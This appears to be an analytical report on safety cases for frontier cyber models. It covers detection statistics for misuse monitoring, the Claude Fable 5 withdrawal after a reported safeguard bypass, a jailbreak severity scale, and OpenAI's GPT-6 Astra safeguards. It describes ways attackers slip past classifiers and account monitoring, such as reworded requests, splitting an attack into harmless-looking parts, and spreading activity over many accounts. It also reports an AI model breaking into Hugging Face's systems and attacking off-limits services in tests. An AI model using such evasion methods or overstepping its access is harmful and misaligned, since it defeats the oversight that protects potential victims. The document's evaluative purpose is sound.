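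Suppose the developer plants 50 accounts and catches 40. The measured detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. If the developer catches all 50, it could still be missing up to about 6% of such accounts, since with a true miss rate of 6% it would catch all 50 about 5% of the time. To lower that limit to 1%, the developer would need to plant about 300 accounts and catch them all.

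These calculations treat each account as a separate trial. Suppose instead that five testers each run ten linked accounts, and the developer finds whole networks at a time. If it catches four of the five networks, it has still caught 40 of the 50 accounts, but the test has in effect only five trials, and the interval runs from about 28% to over 99%.

The developer should also record when it catches each account and what the tester has obtained by then. If it catches 20 of the 40 only after the tester has all the answers, the useful detection rate is 40%. In an attack like GTG-1002's, a break-in can take a few hours, so even a one-day delay may be too long.

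The rate holds only for attackers who behave like the testers. If the testers imitate a lone novice, their result is little evidence of how well monitoring would work against 4,000 accounts sending four prompts each. The developer could plant a separate group of accounts for each attacker in its attacker model, but it would still have no rate for a method that nobody had thought to imitate.

OpenAI already measures something similar for a different safeguard. The outline of its *Combatting adversarial distillation* separates resistance to extraction from campaign detection and enforcement. OpenAI can calculate a rate for resistance because it knows how many attacks it has made. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against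 GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a large improvement in the model's defences, but it doesn't show how often OpenAI would find the people making the attempts.

### What a ban achieves

A banned user may open or buy another account. When Anthropic banned accounts in earlier distillation campaigns, others replaced them within hours, according to the law and policy site Just Security. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated ones to make them harder to spot.

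Even good detection loses much of its value when an attacker can use several accounts. Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of catching each account before the attacker gets what they want. If that chance stays the same each time, an attacker who tries five accounts has about a 67% chance of succeeding with at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). Banning linked accounts together helps, because the attacker may lose all five at once. Stolen accounts add a further difficulty because they come with a real customer's payment details and history.

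Attackers can also take their work to another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a threat actor may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Each company then sees only part of the operation, and that part may look harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the spies' use of Claude.

Developers have responded by sharing information. Anthropic says industry partners had seen some of the same distillers on their own platforms, which helped it identify them. OpenAI passed details of the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability. US security agencies also recommend sharing intelligence between providers, according to eSecurity Planet. This should make it harder for an attacker to move to another provider, but it won't help with models that people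 run on their own computers, where there is no account to ban.

Monitoring also depends on records, and some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their conversations. An automatic classifier can still check each of these customers' requests as it arrives, but investigators can't later connect a series of harmless-looking tasks like those the GTG-1002 operators used to disguise their attacks. A detection rate measured with planted accounts on an ordinary service therefore doesn't apply to these customers. With 30-day retention, as for Claude Fable 5, investigators could have reviewed all of the July distillation campaign, but only a small part of the 15 months over which the Iranian articles appeared.

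OpenAI's answer to returning attackers is that bans don't have to stop everyone. According to 新智元, it aims to make distillers get less material, more slowly and at greater cost. That is a reasonable goal against someone who needs millions of answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in three distillation campaigns, or roughly 670 per account, so if accounts had been banned early, the attackers would have needed more of them to collect as much. An attacker who needs only a few dozen answers might get them all from one account before it is banned.

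### Privacy and wrongful bans

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate monitoring system will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to serious misusers, and its monitoring system flags 80% of the misusers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would produce 80 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts would belong to a misuser.

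If the developer bans every flagged account automatically, it wrongly bans about 10,000 people, some of whom may lose a tool they need for work. If staff check each account first, they can prevent most of these bans, but they then read the private conversations of 10,000 innocent people. A better classifier reduces both harms, but with any given classifier the developer has to choose between them or accept missing more misusers. Keeping data longer and sharing more of it between companies improve detection, but they also expose more of innocent users' data.

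Planted accounts are a poor way to measure wrongful bans. If the developer planted 50 legitimate accounts and banned none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, or 600,000 people on this service. The developer would learn more by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of real bans and by publishing how many appeals succeed.

The GTG-1002 operators posed as security testers, so a system trained to catch them is also likely to wrongly flag real security testers more often than other customers. Biologists have the same problem with classifiers for biological weapons. Identity-based access to cyber models, which OpenAI has adopted, could reduce these errors, but users have to give up some privacy to get it.

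Measures against distillation affect legitimate customers too. OpenAI now checks for leaked reasoning in the instructions its models send to other software, and removes stored reasoning if a user edits an earlier message. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. OpenAI justifies the measures by arguing that the exact reasoning helps copiers most. In its experiments, smaller models trained on the exact reasoning did better at cybersecurity tasks than those trained on summaries.

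Anthropic also addresses the broader question of why it keeps developing and releasing models that people can misuse for cyberattacks on this scale. It replies that defenders need the same abilities, and that its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. This supports making the model available despite the risk, but it doesn't help to show how much of the misuse Anthropic detects.

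## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both versions, after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The controls barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

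### Anthropic's case for release

Anthropic gave its reasons for releasing Fable 5 in a launch post, a system card (a report on the model's tests) and a statement on the day of the order. It didn't arrange them as a claim tree like the one in AISI's example case, but they fit one:

- With its safeguards, Fable 5 poses risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry.
  - Classifiers catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Evidence:* tests without any attempt at evasion.
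  - A universal jailbreak is very expensive to find. *Evidence:* thousands of hours of red teaming without one.
  - Other jailbreaks are narrow and unlikely to reach the most dangerous abilities. *Evidence:* a classifier margin that deliberately blocks many harmless requests.
  - Anthropic will quickly detect and stop attacks that succeed. *Evidence:* monitoring, supported by 30-day retention of customers' data.

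The top claim comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. AISI's example compares risk with a fixed threshold, but Anthropic compares it with the risk from other companies' products. Much of the later dispute depended on this choice of comparison.

Test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show why the model needed safeguards. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The gap was much smaller when models had to reproduce a known flaw from a description, with Mythos 5 scoring 83.8% and Opus 4.8 78.1%. A bypass that only helps find flaws is therefore less useful to attackers than one that gets the model to build exploits.

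On another exploit-building test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, as long as nobody evades the classifiers.

### The safety margin

A classifier can't always distinguish an attacker from a defender, because both look for flaws in software. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that the company considered probably harmless. It calls this range of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger than in any earlier launch.

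The margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose that a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, that truly dangerous requests score at least 80, and that a jailbreak lowers a request's score by 20 points. If the classifier blocks everything above 70, a dangerous request that would normally score 85 now scores 65 and gets through. If the classifier blocks everything above 50, it still catches that request. The jailbreak then works only for requests that would normally score between 50 and 70, none of which are truly dangerous. A jailbreak that lowered scores by 40 points would get the same dangerous request past either threshold.

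Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets through a request that the safety margin should have blocked but that is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones.

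The margin inconveniences ordinary users. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Three days later it acknowledged that many users found them too broad.

### How hard is a universal jailbreak?

The evidence for this claim is weaker than "thousands of hours" suggests. Most of the hours itemised in the system card come from a public bounty programme, whose participants made about 100,000 attempts over what Anthropic estimates was around 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task, and no universal one. But they were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5, and they couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after the classifier blocked them. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew only 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

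Even if we accept the substitute model, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is consistent with a true rate of up to about one per 330 hours (the 95% upper limit). The public could easily spend 330 hours on attempts in a day.

AISI tested the launch version of the safeguards on Fable 5 and made more progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. In about two more days, they extended the jailbreak to longer tasks with tools and sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps. They couldn't yet get it to complete long tasks reliably, but they were still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned that the results were interim and that the time taken didn't measure how Fable 5's safeguards compare with others.

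Other testers had mixed results. Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw when the model had safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The company had developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, both with their usual safeguards.

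The new safeguards were much harder to defeat than the old ones. Anthropic expected them to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". But several days of work can be worthwhile for a criminal who expects to make money from a break-in, so the safety case also depends on detecting attacks that get through.

That is the purpose of the 30-day retention rule, which covers all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic that comes through other companies' cloud services. The June episode didn't test this part of the case, because Anthropic learned of the bypass from Amazon rather than from its own monitoring.

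### The order of 12 June

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) is the fullest independent account, based on conversations with more than half a dozen people on various sides. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, promptly told the company about the bypass. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also expressed concern about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models.

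Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported on 15 June that Amazon's reason for testing the safeguards was still unclear.

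Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials about the matter on the evening of 11 June and the following morning.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* describes the concern as powerful cyber capabilities reaching "people who shouldn't have them". A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access.

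A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue. The claim that it refused and this denial could both be partly true. By all accounts Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor, and an official who wanted the model offline that afternoon might well have taken this as a refusal.

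The government probably had other reasons for the order besides the bypass. It had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of links to China. The report also said the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic and the Pentagon were also in a legal dispute over military use of its models, though Sacks denied that this was connected to the order.

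Nolan also mentions a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the bypass. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company. Anthropic could have searched its retained data for other uses of the technique, but its 30 June account doesn't mention such a search.

### Does any bypass defeat the case?

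The Amazon researchers gave the model software containing flaws. It refused a direct request for a security review but did related work when they presented the task differently. In its first statement, Anthropic said the model had found a few minor flaws that were already known. It later added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which she adds that some of the flaws were publicly known and others deliberately planted, and that people had to do several steps by hand to turn the model's output into test scripts.

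Anthropic then ran the same examples on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and did not justify a recall.

The government judged the bypass by a different standard. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, the danger comes from the model behind the safeguards, so a simple bypass is alarming even if its first users got nothing valuable. If a reworded request works within days of release, another may give access to the exploit-building ability that Opus 4.8 mostly lacks.

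Neither standard is enough alone. If any bypass were grounds for withdrawal, no current model could stay on the market. Anthropic had said at the launch that people would find bypasses, so one more narrow one didn't contradict its case. According to press accounts, officials later demanded safeguards nobody could get around. Experts told Herrera and Nolan that this was impossible. But the demand Sacks described was to fix one known bypass or withdraw the model, which a developer can do without perfect safeguards.

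Anthropic's comparison was also limited to flaws that were already known or that the researchers had planted, and weaker models could find those too. An attacker would use the same technique on software whose flaws nobody has found, where a stronger model might do better. In one of Anthropic's tests, models searched for new flaws through about 830 entry points in open-source software. Mythos 5 caused a crash or worse in 80.0% of them and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, a difference of about 150 entry points. The examples in Amazon's report were too easy to show whether the technique gave access to that ability.

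Settling the question would require testing the bypass on tasks that only Mythos-class models can do. If Fable 5 still failed or the classifiers blocked the attempts, Anthropic would be right that the bypass reached only the safety margin. If Fable 5 succeeded, the bypass would be evidence against the top claim, even if the original examples were harmless. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the examples in the report.

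The same change of wording got an answer past both Fable 5's refusal training and its classifiers, which is a small warning about relying on layered safeguards. But Anthropic regards the request as a borderline case that it had blocked only out of caution, so the episode doesn't show that the layers would fail together on a dangerous request.

### The fix and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so its approval is some evidence for the safeguards, although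 the public has only Anthropic's account of it.

The 99% figure applies to one reported technique, not to jailbreaks in general. An attacker can also keep trying until an answer gets through, so the claim that such answers are too vague to be useful matters as much as the 99%.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. But in Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had found the same flaws. If the comparison is right, the fix took little or no capability away from attackers.

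The new classifier made Fable 5 less useful to programmers. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about the model's restrictions even before this change.

The model could have returned without the government accepting Anthropic's view of the bypass. Besides the new classifier, Anthropic had promised earlier access for government testers, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Any of these promises, or Lutnick's aim, could have mattered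 as much as the classifier.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In June there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, numbered from CJS-0 for a jailbreak that is merely informational up to CJS-4 for a critical one. The levels in between are low, medium and high.

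Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, though Anthropic gives no exact multiple. If the multiple were three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one, and if it were five, 125 times.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work or makes experts much faster | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
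| Breadth | The technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | It works for a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It works almost at once, for someone with little skill in using AI | It takes many attempts and skilled prompting |
| Discoverability | It is public or easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret |

The total gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

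Unlike a zero on the other axes, a zero for capability gain makes the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would put the Amazon bypass at CJS-0. An assessor who thought it gave access to Mythos-level searches for new flaws would score the gain above zero, and the simplicity of the technique would then raise the level. The scale makes it clear that the two sides disagree about capability gain, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement. It also has no axis for what a bypass suggests about undiscovered weaknesses, which was the best reason for the government's concern.

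The announcement of 30 June said that Anthropic would begin emergency measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were already using to cripple power grids or banks. It didn't say how severe a jailbreak would have to be for Anthropic to withdraw a model. An agreed threshold would have helped in June, when the two sides had to argue about it over the phone in an afternoon.

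### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool that many programs use. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Suppose someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been large because the attacker would have had a way into a vast number of systems that nobody knew how to protect. The jailbreak would then have been scored on the other three axes and rated severe.

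Suppose someone uses the same jailbreak to find the same flaw today. Log4Shell is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. The scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model's output is the same in both cases, but attackers now have other tools that find the flaw.

This is a sensible way to decide which reports staff should deal with first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws. A flaw's CVSS base score describes the flaw itself and stays the same over time, but a CJS score can become out of date when another company releases a model. Someone therefore has to keep repeating the comparison with other companies' models.

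Log4Shell is also an unusually clear example, because it is well known when scanners began to detect it. It is harder to tell when other models have caught up with a general skill such as finding new flaws. SecurityBrief New Zealand points out that a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or money an attack takes. A weaker model that needs a week of expert guidance to find a flaw hasn't really matched one that finds it for a novice in an hour.

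### When open-weight models catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. If that lag holds, abilities that were new with Fable 5 in June 2026 would reach open-weight models in December 2026 or January 2027. A jailbreak that unlocked those abilities could have been critical in June but would then become CJS-0, even if Fable 5 and its safeguards had not changed.

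The estimate combines many skills into a single figure. Opus 4.8 was close to Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws but far behind at building exploits for Firefox, and open-weight models may be similarly uneven. A developer would need to compare models on the specific ability that a jailbreak unlocks before lowering the jailbreak's score.

Comparing one model with others can also hide the damage they jointly make possible. Suppose two companies each offer a model, and attackers can do 30 units of damage a year with either one or both. If only one company withdraws its model, attackers use the other and the damage stays the same. Each company can truthfully claim that its own model adds no damage, but withdrawing both would prevent all 30 units.

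The choice of baseline models therefore matters. OpenAI can restrict GPT-5.5, and Anthropic can restrict Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. Open-weight models are thus the fairest baseline for what attackers would have anyway. If a developer includes its own earlier models in the baseline, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

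If open-weight models will have an ability in six or seven months, safeguards on today's model can only delay attackers' access to it. The delay is valuable if defenders use it, which is why Anthropic first gave Mythos models to organisations that could find and fix flaws in important software. Suppose these defenders fix 5% of the remaining serious flaws each month. After six and a half months they will have fixed about 28%, or about 77% if they fix 20% a month. If a universal jailbreak gave attackers access one month after release, defenders would have fixed only 5% or 20% by then.

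### The scale since the relaunch

Anthropic was still using the four axes on 1 September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. This doesn't rule out jailbreaks at the four lower levels, and the system card doesn't assign levels to the testers' individual findings. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have helped to draft the scale, but that doesn't commit them to act on its scores.

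Anthropic's rules about what to block have changed more than the scale has. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. It still blocks searches in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often don't have the source. Anthropic's policy also now permits inputs that demonstrate a flaw, but not working exploits. So less than three months after the withdrawal, Anthropic was openly allowing much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5.

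The new tests exposed another difficulty in measuring capability gain. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible jailbreaks. In ten of them, the testers divided an attack into parts that each looked harmless. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, but a less capable model had to supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do as well unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added nothing. To check this, testers would have to give the weaker model the same tasks without Fable 5.1's help. If it failed, Fable 5.1 contributed to the attack, even though each of its answers was within the rules.

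## OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the general public on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. That rating ruled out an inability argument, so the case for release had to depend on safeguards. OpenAI gave its reasons in a system card and several shorter posts, but did not publish the fuller report behind its decision.

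### What the framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat.

A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

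OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on real software in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used browser, and another 12 to adapt it to the official release, which had protections missing from the version it attacked first. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's access. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. On that evidence, the Critical rating may be slightly cautious.

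The framework requires safeguards before the release of a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. OpenAI is supposed to identify each way that severe harm could happen, choose safeguards against it, and set a threshold for how well each safeguard must work. Against malicious users, it can make three kinds of claim:

- **Robustness:** users can't get the dangerous capability out of the model.
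- **Usage monitoring:** OpenAI stops or catches misusers before they do an unacceptable amount of harm.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who get the capability won't use it to cause severe harm.

The framework gives examples of suitable evidence for High models only. For Critical models, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified an adequate standard for safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

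The standard was still missing when Astra arrived. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, but allowed other work to continue. Whether this partial pause satisfied the instruction to halt depends on whether those requirements count as the missing standard. On 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

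The 2025 framework therefore left a general release at this level possible without saying what would justify one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, sets a goal for the safeguards, which must "robustly prevent" malicious actors from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. The post gives no measurable threshold for "robustly".

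OpenAI makes the decision itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision, and the chief executive or someone they designate decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can also decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. For Astra, the group and the leadership relied on an internal Safeguards Report, and the system card contains a public summary of it.

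The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, as long as OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor. OpenAI did not use this provision for Astra, whereas Anthropic's case for Fable 5 depended on a comparison with other companies' models.

### The implied argument

The top claim, in OpenAI's words, is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The system card isn't a safety case, but its evidence on misuse fits the framework's three kinds of claim:

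| Kind of claim | Claim about Astra | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The model refuses prohibited cyber requests, even disguised ones | Jailbreak tests of the model alone |
| Usage monitoring | Classifiers block harmful answers in real time | Tests on difficult examples, and red teaming of the whole system |
| Usage monitoring | OpenAI finds and restricts accounts that show a pattern of misuse | A description of the procedures |
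| Trust-based access | Only vetted users get advanced help, and they use it for defence | Vetting rules, and tests of what each level of access allows |

OpenAI considers both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, whereas AISI's example case considers only a lone novice. The worst scenarios OpenAI considers are an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major breach of international financial systems.

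For biological weapons, OpenAI is less worried about a single answer that gets past one safeguard, because an attacker would probably need repeated help over many steps. This reasoning is weaker for cyber attacks, because an attacker can use one working exploit many times.

The system card also covers harm that Astra might cause without a user asking for it. OpenAI added a separate monitor for this after another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In one test, Astra never attacked an off-limits service planted beside its assigned task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of attempts. The test measures how the model behaves on its own initiative, so it doesn't show whether a criminal could get Astra's help.

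### What the 91.5% measures

In its post of 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives the same figure, with a 95% confidence interval from 88.4% to 94.4%. OpenAI doesn't state the number of prompts, but an interval of that width implies roughly 300 to 400.

The test covers only the model's own refusals, with the production classifiers switched off. It uses a fixed set of prompts written by AI attackers, including OpenAI's automated red-teaming system, GPT-Red. The share of attacks that OpenAI would stop in practice could be higher than this figure, because the classifiers might stop many of the remaining 8.5%, or lower, because a real attacker can learn from each refusal and try something else.

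Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data. The published refusal rate of 91.5% is an average over both halves. Astra must have refused at least 83% of the new attacker's prompts to reach that average, even if it refused every prompt from the familiar attackers. So it had learned more than how to recognise the attackers it trained against.

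The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol probably makes Astra look better than it should, because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Attackers that had practised on Astra might have found prompts that worked better against it.

If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI ran a second test in which attackers could adapt over several turns, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models, although OpenAI notes that the test becomes especially hard as the number of attempts rises.

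Results on more ordinary cyber requests were mixed. OpenAI scored responses from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe), again without giving sample sizes. On chats from real use, Astra averaged 0.970, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.983. On simulated tasks based on records of real cyber work, where the model takes actions as well as answering, Astra scored 0.997, above Sol's 0.985.

### Blocking harmful answers

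When Astra doesn't refuse, other systems may still block the answer. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject. If so, it passes the conversation to a slower AI model, which decides whether the answer falls into a prohibited category. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a further check is complete.

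OpenAI tested this monitoring on difficult examples drawn from real traffic, its investigators' cases and synthetic conversations. OpenAI describes the slower model's performance as comparable to GPT-5.5. If that means the monitor misses about as much as it did for GPT-5.5, each miss matters more because GPT-6 Astra is far more capable.

The system card doesn't report how many of the jailbreaks that defeat Astra's refusals would also get past the classifiers. If the classifiers missed one in ten of them, 0.85% of the original attempts would succeed. If the techniques that defeated the refusals also worked against the classifiers, the figure would be close to 8.5%.

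Red teaming of the complete system is better evidence on this point. OpenAI used ExploitBench, a test in which models build exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Without the standard restrictions, Astra scored 100%, although it may have learned about some of the flaws in training. With the safeguards on, neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a successful exploit.

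Searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place and continues to test them. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found, how long each one took or how widely each one worked.

OpenAI says that one part of its automated red teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. That is a large effort, but it doesn't show how hard Astra is to jailbreak, because OpenAI doesn't say how many serious jailbreaks the search found. Each would have taken an average of about 100,000 GPU-hours if the search found two, or about 1,000 if it found 200. In its own framework, OpenAI suggests measuring red-team success against the resources used, which would require that count.

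Much of the internal red team could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's detailed safeguard policies. Outsiders have access to neither, which makes the testers' failures more reassuring.

### Watching accounts

OpenAI's attacker model includes people who split an attack into permissible steps, as the GTG-1002 operators did. Because these attackers may spread the steps across sessions, accounts and products, OpenAI also looks at patterns of use.

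When an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it automatically and sometimes manually. The company can then add monitoring, restrict access to advanced capabilities, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can apply stricter rules to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Under these rules, the model refuses most cyber work that could serve either attackers or defenders.

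Many people use Astra through another company's software. That company can attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the company's other users. The identifier is optional, and without it misuse is harder to trace to an individual.

In its framework, OpenAI suggested several kinds of evidence, including how quickly staff detect misuse and act on it, how long a known jailbreak takes to fix, and how many accounts a red team can open without detection. The system card gives no figures for any of these, which is the largest gap in the public case. The bans OpenAI has disclosed show that it removes some attackers, but not how many it misses.

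### The Daybreak programme

To show that a flaw is serious, a defender may have to build an exploit, just as an attacker would. OpenAI tries to tell them apart by checking who the user is, through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, also called Daybreak.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduced two tiers in August 2026:

| Access | Models | Intended work |
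|---|---|---|
| Standard | General models with full cyber safeguards | Ordinary use |
| Daybreak Blue | General models with looser cyber safeguards | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches |
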